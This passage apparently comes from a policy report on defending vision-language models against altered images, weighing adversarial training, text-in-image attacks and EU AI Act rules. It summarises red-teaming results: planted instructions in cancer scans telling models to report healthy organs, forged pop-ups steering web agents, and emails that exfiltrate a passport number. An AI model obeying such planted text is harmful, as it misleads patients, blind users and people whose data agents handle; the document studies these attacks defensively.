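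Robustness does not have to cause such a large drop. Malik and colleagues measured scores of 86.4 for the original CLIP, 77.1 for FARE4 and 83.4 for AdvXLCLIP-L. When they also trained the rest of the model on adversarial images, the AdvXLCLIP-L score rose to 84.8. The drop may therefore come more from fine-tuning on a narrow set of images than from robustness itself.

A defended model can also withstand an attack by relying less on the picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why TeCoA resists attacks meant to make it produce a particular sentence. At 4/255, neither TeCoA nor one of their own models produced the sentence when captioning the attacked pictures, but TeCoA's captions scored only 65.2, compared with 113.3 for the other model's. A test that counts only successful attacks would rate the two models equally.

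Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that attacking a defended model required more visible changes to the picture. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, some altered pictures even seemed to contain visible parts of the attacker's sentence. This side effect would give sighted users, but not blind users, a better chance of becoming suspicious.

Adversarial training might also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Classes that closely resemble each other could lose the most when a model stops using fine detail, and the main results for LLaVA are averages, so they don't show this. Adversarial training might also weaken privacy. If it makes a model's outputs unusually stable when its training pictures are slightly altered, an outsider might use that stability to work out whether a particular picture was in the training data. That would matter more for a model trained on hospital scans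 than for one trained on public web pages.

Altered images would have to make up anywhere from a few in 10,000 to more than half of all images before a defence was worthwhile, depending on the product. This favours requirements that vary by product and counts against requiring the older defences in every deployed model. A broad requirement is easier to justify with encoders that perform almost as well on ordinary images as undefended ones.

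## Attacks that pixel-level defences do not cover

The defences described so far all target small changes to pixel values. An attacker can instead put a conspicuous patch in the picture, add a false label, or write an instruction that the model reads correctly and follows. If these methods are easier, a rule that covers only small pixel changes may protect users less than the test scores suggest.

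### Why the protection does not carry over

Adversarial training at 4/255 prepares a model for changes in which no pixel value moves by more than 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small share of the pixels by any amount and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, moving every value in the dog photograph by 4/255 shifted the total by about 53. A square 60 pixels wide, about 3% of the picture, can shift it just as far if each value inside moves by half the brightness range. Training at 4/255 doesn't include changes this large, so a high score against 4/255 attacks is not evidence that the model can resist patches.

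Printed words are a different problem because the model may read them correctly. Suppose someone sticks a note with the word "lamp" on a mug and photographs it. FARE trains an encoder to give ordinary pictures like this one nearly the same encodings as the original CLIP does. If the original CLIP classified the mug as a lamp, the FARE encoder would too.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested how misleading text in pictures causes vision-language models to make mistakes. Two open models answered questions about 600 pictures correctly 88.9% of the time, but adding misleading text to the pictures lowered their accuracy to 57.1%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. Blurring, fading, tilting or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised it only to 64.6%, so a filter that leaves the words legible does little to prevent these mistakes.

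### False labels

*SCAM* (2025) presents a collection of real photographs of objects with misleading labels. It reports that the version of CLIP used in LLaVA-1.5 recognised 99.2% of the objects without the labels and 33.9% with them. A SigLIP encoder's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 87.3%, so the labels' effect depends a good deal on the encoder.

Some complete models resist simple labels well. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 99.1% of questions about the *SCAM* photographs, but only 54.8% on another collection, for which a vision-language model had chosen misleading words to suit each picture. Three open models scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on that collection.

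False text can also mislead models about video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with questions about 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, such as whether a needle or bleeding was visible. Text overlaid on the whole clip cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%.

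On ten clips that showed bleeding, adding a caption that said there was none cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. When the text was disguised as ordinary device information, Gemini's accuracy fell only to 93%, but the disguised text worked as well as the obvious caption on o4-mini-high. Asking the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made o4-mini-high worse. The models often got these assessments wrong too, so the text affected more than the final answer.

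### Instructions in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope images. The attack was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placed in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. The table combines all three placements.

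| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or low-contrast writing, which a doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast made the attack much less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defences, a prompt instruction to behave ethically and a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content. The ethical instruction cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither defence helped the other three models.

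These models date from 2024 and the sample of images was small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The attacker also needs access to the image before the model receives it, but hospitals receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs. Someone who can alter a scan could also add faint pixel changes, but writing a sentence on the scan takes no knowledge of machine learning.

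### Agents that act on what they see

An agent that obeys false text can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put forged alerts and instructions into 1,083 tasks involving websites, desktop and phone screens, documents and videos. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their original prompts told some agents to trust on-screen alerts, which made the attack easier. With more neutral prompts, the attack still succeeded 50.6% of the time on average. Its success rate against GPT-5 was 67% on desktop tasks, and against Gemini 3 Pro it ranged from 16% on documents to 65% on desktop tasks.

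In on-screen tasks, an attack counted as successful if the model chose to click inside the malicious button. The clicks were not carried out, so the figures measure bad decisions rather than damage. A prompt telling agents to put safety first cut the average success rate from 55.2% with the original prompts to 19.5%. However, the alerts stayed the same, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the new prompt.

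*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker who knew how each one worked and could revise a malicious pop-up over ten rounds. The pop-ups looked ordinary, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, but the button led to a fake login page, a request for permission or a harmful download. Agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B completed the harmful step about 92% of the time, averaged across the 10 or 11 defences tested on each type of agent. With one defence on one type of agent, the attack succeeded 16% of the time when the pop-up was fixed and 81% of the time when the attacker could revise it.

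The same pop-ups also worked 84% to 95% of the time on average against two other models released in 2026, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. The attack could succeed even when an agent read the screenshot correctly, because the screenshot did not show where the button led. Even a perfectly robust vision encoder would therefore not have revealed the deception.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work, called CHAI, in which text in a robot's surroundings changed what the robot did next.

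Faint pixel changes can also redirect agents. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) did this by altering a single image on a web page. But these attacks can become unreliable when the rest of the page changes. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), two standard pixel attacks succeeded only about 5% and 7% of the time against one screen-reading agent. A version designed for changing pages did better, but an attacker who can display a pop-up has little reason to develop one.

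### What helps against misleading text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes CLIP less sensitive to text in images without retraining the model. CLIP's layers contain attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the image. Some heads focus on text and pass its content to the vector that summarises the whole image. The method ranks the heads by how strongly they focus on text, then switches them off one at a time. It keeps only the changes that help and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point.

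Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a version of a 100-class ImageNet test with misleading words added, and fell by less than one point on the ordinary version. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered encoders for uses where manipulation is a greater danger than poor reading of text. The encoders might suit a tool that classifies skin lesions, but not one that reads letters aloud. The method also changes only what reaches the summary vector, so it may do little for a model like LLaVA, which does not use that vector.

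Lu and colleagues' defence works from outside the model, so a company could use it with a commercial model whose weights are secret. It finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise it uses the model's answer for the original picture. Across all the attacked pictures, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 72.7% to 85.8% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 46.8% to 78.0%.

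The defence did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures when the question had nothing to do with text, but when the answer depended on reading text, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score. The attacks came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to beat this defence. The defence also has a more basic limit. If someone puts an aspirin label on a bottle of another medicine, a model that reads "aspirin" has read the label correctly, and a person would probably also think the bottle contained aspirin.

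Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended adversarial training for web agents from pixels to whole pages in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*. The attacker tries to get private data, such as a password, by adding content such as a fake verification form to the page. This changes both the screenshot and the text description that the agent receives.

The training has three stages. A 12-billion-parameter model first copies successful examples from a larger one. It then learns to keep working on its task when the page contains an attack, using reasoning that refers only to the task. Finally it plays both attacker and agent, and each role improves against the other. These are the results on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of realistic web tasks that the agent had not trained on:

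| Defence | Private data revealed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Safety prompt only | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial safety training | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Training and safety prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The safety prompt alone did very well on security, but the agent hardly completed any tasks. Training roughly halved the leaks, and combining it with the prompt gave the best security. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, and even the best agent failed about nine tasks in ten. Liu and colleagues tested only attempts to steal data. The table shows results against a fixed attacker model, but they also matched agents and attackers from different stages of training against each other. By the end of training, the attacker had become specialised in getting past trained agents, so the table may understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

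Detectors can also make an agent less useful by raising so many false alarms that a user would soon switch them off. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained a detector on their attack pages, it stopped every attack but also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other.

### Text, sound and other inputs

A rule for "multimodal" models would also have to cover attacks that don't involve pictures. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give a sentence nearly the same encoding after someone changes a character. To find a damaging change, it tries up to 50 positions in the sentence, picks the one where a change does the most damage, and then tries up to 50 characters there.

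LEAF, which makes CLIP's text encoder more robust, raised accuracy after a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3% on AG-News, a test that sorts news stories by topic. Only models with both a robust image encoder and a robust text encoder resisted attacks on both images and text. LEAF is relevant to image search and image generators, which use CLIP's text encoder, but not to LLaVA, which takes only the vision encoder from CLIP. LEAF also would not stop attacks that put written instructions in pictures, because those instructions reach the model through the vision encoder.

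In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested encoders that put pictures, sound, video and other inputs into one shared set of vectors. Adversarial changes of up to 2/255 cut the accuracy of one encoder, UniBind, from 70.6% to 7.7% on sounds, from 72.9% to 8.9% on thermal images and from 71.8% to zero on three-dimensional shapes. The 2/255 limit is hard to interpret for sound, because it doesn't establish whether a listener would hear the change.

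Training a small network for each kind of input, while leaving the encoders unchanged, improved accuracy under attack by up to 47 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 4/255. This is surprising because Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA could not learn robustness from the output of a fragile, frozen encoder. Independent researchers need to test the method with attacks tailored to the added networks. Even if it withstands them, a developer would have to train a network for every kind of input the model accepts.

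### If attackers can switch methods

Suppose faint pixel changes succeed with probability a before a defence and a′ after it, and the best visible attack succeeds with probability b. An attacker who always picks the better method loses only

$$\max(a,b)-\max(a',b)$$

If a defence cuts the success rate of pixel attacks from 75% to 10% but printed text works 90% of the time, the attacker's best chance of success stays at 90%. If people spot and remove two-thirds of the printed-text attacks before they do harm, the success rate of those attacks falls to 30%, and the defence lowers the attacker's best chance from 75% to 30%. The value of a pixel-level requirement therefore depends heavily on whether people check the images.

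Supporters of the requirement can fairly say that people can notice a patch or a printed instruction but not a faint pixel change. A seller who wants an assistant to describe a damaged car as in good condition can't write that instruction across a photograph that buyers will see. Visitors to a website can also report visible attacks, and a company can search its stored images for suspicious text.

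This reply is weaker for blind users, who cannot inspect the picture, and for agents that work unattended. Text can also be hard to see. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep hid instructions in images with techniques such as white text on a white background. In one test, a model asked to add a simple page to a website also added a login system that gave the attacker control. DeepKeep says the affected models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it sells AI security and the article gives no success rates.

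Pixel-level training might help against the faintest writing. If each pixel of the text differs from its background by no more than 4 brightness levels, the text is a change within the 4/255 limit and would not affect a model that was fully robust to changes of that size. Slightly darker text would exceed the limit.

Pixel-level defences help most when an attacker wants a model to misdescribe a picture that other people will also see. They help much less against planted messages, such as a fraudulent link or a fake password request. Outsiders can seldom make a commercial model repeat a chosen sentence by faintly altering an image, so it is much easier for them to write the sentence in the picture.

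This evidence most supports securing the system around the model, since limits on an agent's actions apply however the attacker fooled it. It also weakens the case for requiring one named defence everywhere. Any required test would need to cover printed text and deceptive pages as well as pixel changes.

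## What law, standards and developers already do

The EU's AI Act comes closer to Schlarmann and Hein's recommendation than the other rules discussed here. It explicitly requires developers to defend against adversarial examples, which are altered images and other inputs designed to make a model fail, but only in products it classes as high-risk. The requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the standard that should explain how to comply is still a draft.

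### What Article 15 demands

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. A stranger who alters an image to mislead someone else's AI tool fits that description well.

Developers' technical solutions must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. "Where appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement. A company whose images all come from its own cameras could argue that it needs no special measures, while a company that accepts pictures from the public would find that harder to argue.

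The article sets a performance requirement but does not name a defence, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks, and Article 13 of the Act requires a product's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity the developer has tested. A buyer should therefore learn something about how the product performs under attack, but the developer has considerable freedom to choose the test.

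Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 of the Act separates the two. A model's ability to cope with slightly different scans from a hospital's new X-ray machine counts as robustness, while its ability to cope with a scan that someone has altered on purpose counts as cybersecurity. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act.

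The separation affects how much developers must do. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, perhaps because developers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes. The result is odd for an honest user, because the developer must try harder to cope with a blurred photograph than with one a fraudster has altered, even though the altered one could do far more harm.

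According to Nolte and colleagues, how much resilience the Act requires depends on the product's purpose and on the state of the art. Developers may balance the Act's requirements against each other and leave an acceptable level of risk. The duty could become stricter as the state of the art improves. For example, LLaVA now captions ordinary images as well with the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-H as with the original CLIP, so developers have a weaker argument that a robust encoder would reduce accuracy on such images too much.

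The Act regulates whole systems, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a developer must assess each component, including pre-trained parts and the model's inputs. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's encoder would therefore have to consider the encoder's weaknesses, but could respond by retraining the encoder, filtering images or limiting what the product does with the model's answers.

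### Which products it covers, and when

Only high-risk AI systems have to meet Article 15. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area such as education, employment or law enforcement.

Of the three deployments compared earlier, the radiology aid would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The captioning tool needs protection most, but it falls outside the sensitive areas, so Article 15 would not apply to it unless it too counted as a medical device.

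According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU took machinery such as the warehouse robot out of the full high-risk regime in 2026 because two sets of rules might overlap. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, so the robot's maker will probably still face a version of Article 15, although the robot has much less need of protection against altered images.

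The Act does cover some products that take images from strangers, such as AI tools for recruitment, which is one of the sensitive uses. A job applicant could alter a scanned certificate so that a recruiter's tool misreads it. This may harm the recruiter, who is using the tool honestly, and the other applicants.

The same 2026 law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it is dated 8 July and entered into force later that month. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. After that, a company that breaches it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*.

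### The unfinished standard

Companies will look to harmonised standards for the details that Article 15 leaves out. These standards are voluntary, but following them brings a legal presumption of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

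The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. A company could meet these requirements and still sell a model that misreads altered images.

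The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, matters more here. Under its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a developer identifies the product's circumstances, weaknesses, threats and risks, then chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. Separate clauses cover measures against adversarial attacks, adversarial testing and acceptance criteria. The testing clause covers which attacks are relevant, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge.

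Those choices could decide whether the standard protects anyone, since a defence such as CSR can look excellent against attackers who don't know about it. The draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but it also allows alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the developer justifies them in the technical documentation. It does not guarantee protection against every attack, which is realistic.

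The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A conspicuous patch or a false label on a bottle does not easily fit that definition, though the draft's broader term, model evasion, might cover them. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, which would include an instruction written in a picture. A developer who tested only faint pixel changes would therefore probably not fully meet the standard.

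Public consultation on the draft standard, prEN 18282, ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, DIN. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure under which a draft that gets a positive response at this stage can skip the final vote. The standards bodies then leave the comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, an objection to a weak test might not change the standard for years.

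Outsiders may also find it hard to see how the standards bodies make these decisions. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For altered images, whether a test allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255 or 8/255 could matter more than anything in Article 15.

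### The largest general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone them, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

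Article 55 sets extra duties, mainly about process, for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose risks could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These developers must carry out and document adversarial testing and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

It is unclear whether the testing has to include altered images. The Act's explanatory text mentions cyberattacks, model theft, leaks and ways around safety measures. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the adversarial examples named in Article 15. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, since most of the listed threats concern theft or misuse of the model. In addition, the testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, and a false description that misleads one user would not normally count as one.

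Smaller models are exempt from these extra duties. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can add models below that level. CLIP processed images 12.8 billion times during training. To reach the threshold, it would have had to use about 800 trillion calculations each time, hundreds of times more than an encoder of its size needs. Article 55 therefore does not cover the publishers of popular encoders, who are well placed to fix a weakness that many products share.

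The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but that following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. The code's safety chapter focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and prescribes steps for assessing and reducing them.

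### Rules elsewhere

American state laws also concentrate on the largest developers and the worst outcomes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model repeated a fraudster's link and someone lost their savings, the loss would fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

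China's 2023 measures on generative AI bind companies that offer such services to the public there. Technical guidance from 2024 shows that regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds. One test required at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions to be acceptable. But it assessed the content of the answers, including politically sensitive content, not resistance to altered images.

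NIST's 2025 taxonomy is guidance with no legal force. It lists three defences that have worked comparatively well against altered inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a model behaves as intended). All three have drawbacks, and NIST does not tell developers to use any of them. The UK code and the matching ETSI standard, EN 304 223, are also voluntary.

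| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A result, with no set level | Names adversarial examples |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, now | A process | No specific duty |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | A process | No specific duty |
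| Draft prEN 18282 | Nobody yet, and voluntary once finished | Mainly a process, with acceptance criteria | Covers adversarial attacks |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The largest developers | A process | No specific duty |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies serving the public in China | A process, with pass marks for content | Main tests concern content |
| NIST's taxonomy | Nobody | Nothing | Describes attacks and defences |
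| UK code and ETSI standard | Organisations that choose to comply | A result with no set level, and a process | Cover adversarial attacks |

None of these rules requires a particular technique, and none sets a minimum score on altered images.

### How Google trained Gemini against attacks

Some developers defend their models though no law tells them how. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5. The attacks were written prompt injections. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

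Google created many realistic conversations involving different tools and private data, then used automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked. For each one, Google produced a response that ignored the instruction and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on these examples. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour. The training included the tool for sending email but not the one for creating calendar events, so the calendar test shows whether the training also helped with an unfamiliar tool.

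The table gives the share of attempts in which each attacker got the passport number. The attackers adapted to the model they were testing.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which relies on strings of random-looking text, almost stopped working. The other two attacks, which use fluent instructions, still succeeded often, and TAP got past Gemini 2.5 nearly every time in the calendar test. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability probably made the fluent attacks harder to stop, because a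 model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

Gemini 2.5 did much better in a less careful test, in which Google reused instructions prepared against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

After the untrusted material, Google added a warning not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate against the older model was 10.8%, so the newer model added only a little protection here. The warning might also block users who want to share their data, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple tests than it would in real use. They recommend combining training with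 limits on the system, such as CaMeL.

Google's researchers also report that adversarial training did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities, and they cite its high score on a public leaderboard. This is evidence that such training does not always make a model worse. It is little evidence of whether defences against altered images would do so, because Google's evaluation mostly concerned text, and a model could score well on a leaderboard even if it had become worse at a task such as reading small print.

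A model trained to ignore planted instructions might also ignore some that an attacker writes in a picture. That training would not help it recognise a photograph altered so that the model's encoder represents it as a bus, because the photograph contains no instruction to ignore.

Google's work weakens the argument that developers will do nothing unless the law makes them. However, Google has a commercial reason to defend against planted instructions, because they threaten the agents it wants to sell. Customers are also more likely to notice that an agent has wrongly forwarded an email than that a model has described a picture falsely.

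### Whether more reasoning helps

OpenAI researchers tested a defence that needs no adversarial training, in which reasoning models spend more computation on each answer (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). With text, this often worked very well. In one test, the researchers gave a model a question and a web page containing both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

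A version of OpenAI's o1 model that could take images was tested on photographs that researchers had altered, by up to 16/255 of the pixel range, to mislead Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The same photographs had fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. The o1 model had to choose the correct label for each picture, and it became more accurate on both altered and unaltered pictures as it reasoned for longer.

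The image results are weaker evidence than the text results. The attackers had prepared the photographs for a different model, and nobody revised them to fool o1. Some of the improvement may also have come from o1 labelling images better in general, since extra reasoning helped with ordinary pictures too. Zaremba and colleagues say researchers still need to try stronger attacks on images.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) gives a less hopeful reading of the same results. Even with more reasoning, o1 did far worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, and it was less robust than vision-language models with adversarial training. In another experiment, an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 described altered pictures, and Claude used the descriptions to choose among 200 labels. Giving Claude much more time to reason did not improve robustness.

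Claude had no access to the pictures in that experiment, so it had little chance of correcting LLaVA's mistakes. A model that can process the picture while it reasons might do better, but the result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' later finding that reasoning modes made little difference. Reasoning seems to help more when the model can read the misleading text and recognise it as an instruction it should ignore than when the encoder has already misread the picture.

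Extra reasoning also makes every answer more expensive, whereas a developer pays for adversarial training once. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, though a company could watch for unusually short reasoning.

### How close this comes to the proposal

No law now in force requires every deployed vision-language model to have defences against altered images. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will create a similar duty for high-risk products, but not for an ordinary captioning tool. Developers of high-risk products will have to decide what is "appropriate" until a standard defines it.

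The law's design supports requiring results in proportion to risk. Supporters of a broader duty can point to its gaps. For example, its list of high-risk uses leaves out blind people who rely on a model to describe strangers' pictures. A proportionate rule would also close that gap if it took account of where images come from.

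## Whether a requirement could be written and checked

A duty to defend models against altered images needs wording that an inspector can apply. It also needs a test that a developer cannot pass while leaving users unprotected. Here are four candidate rules:

1. The training rule: developers must use adversarial training on any vision-language model they release.
2. The score rule: a model must reach a set accuracy on images altered within a set perturbation budget.
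3. The testing rule: developers must let skilled testers who know the model's defences attack it, and must publish the results.
4. The warning rule: developers must tell the companies that deploy a model which image attacks it does not resist.

### How the rules would work in practice

An inspector could check compliance with the training rule from a developer's records. This would catch a developer that had skipped the training, but not one that had done it badly. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA model on attacked images while keeping its CLIP encoder frozen, and that model would comply even though it stopped no attacks. A small firm whose product uses LLaVA could comply by downloading a FARE encoder. If the firm's model had no separate encoder, the firm probably couldn't afford the training required. A publisher of open weights could do the training once for everybody, but people who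 later adapt the encoder may weaken the protection without noticing.

The score rule would catch bad training if the test was strong enough. Developers could game it by training against the official attack or by making captions so vague that they are seldom wrong. A small firm might be able to run the test but have no way to improve a failing model. The rule could also disadvantage open models. Attackers have an open model's weights, so a fair test would use them. A developer that keeps its weights secret could ask for a transfer test, which is much easier to pass at a budget as small as 4/255. An open model might then fail while a secret one with an equally weak encoder passed.

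The testing rule could reveal weaknesses that no official test covers. A developer could weaken it by hiring friendly testers, giving them only two days, or publishing a vague summary. Few people are good at this work, so a small firm might struggle to find or pay them. Outsiders can test an open model without permission, but if they find a flaw, its publisher cannot recall the copies already in use.

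The warning rule costs least, and it gives small firms information they could not easily produce themselves. A developer could easily game it with a sentence such as "this model may misread altered images", which is true of every model. A useful warning would give figures. For LLaVA with FARE4, it could state that an attacker who had the weights and could change pixel values by up to 8/255 cut correct answers about text in pictures from 31.0% to 5.7%. It could add that nobody had tested the model against patches or printed instructions. A firm that read this would know not to let the model read medicine labels in strangers' photographs, but the warning would protect people only if the firm acted on it.

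### One model, two verdicts

Suppose the score rule required a CIDEr score of at least 40 on COCO pictures altered by up to 8/255. Malik and colleagues' results show whether three versions of LLaVA, each with a different adversarially trained encoder, would pass. Sim-CLIP4 is a fine-tuned CLIP encoder similar to FARE4, and AdvXL-H was trained on attacked web pictures at a much larger scale.

| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Single attack | Ensemble attack | Verdict at a pass mark of 40 |
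|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE4 | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 | Passes the first test, fails the second |
| Sim-CLIP4 | 106.80 | 38.06 | 14.96 | Fails both |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 70.91 | 43.90 | Passes both |

Both tests use the same perturbation budget, but the ensemble attack searches much more thoroughly for changes that work. If a regulation specified only that budget, 8/255, whoever chose the attack would determine whether FARE4 passed. The three models score almost the same on ordinary pictures, so a buyer could not otherwise tell them apart.

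The choice of attack can also change how two products compare. On OK-VQA, FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4 both answered about 23% of questions correctly under the single attack. Under the ensemble attack, FARE4 fell to 8.1% and Sim-CLIP4 to 12.8%.

Requiring the ensemble attack would help, but the same problem would return when somebody published a stronger one. Failing a test proves that a model is vulnerable, but passing shows only that the attacks in that test did not succeed often enough for the model to fail. AdvXL-H's margin is also small enough that a different sample of 500 pictures might have put it below 40.

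### Deciding what counts as a failure

A caption score can be calculated with a formula, but other tests need somebody to judge free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that this makes security against attacks harder to define and measure. Earlier researchers asked narrow questions, such as whether an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 can make a classifier choose the wrong label. That problem is still unsolved after a decade. With today's models, people can disagree about whether an attack has even succeeded.

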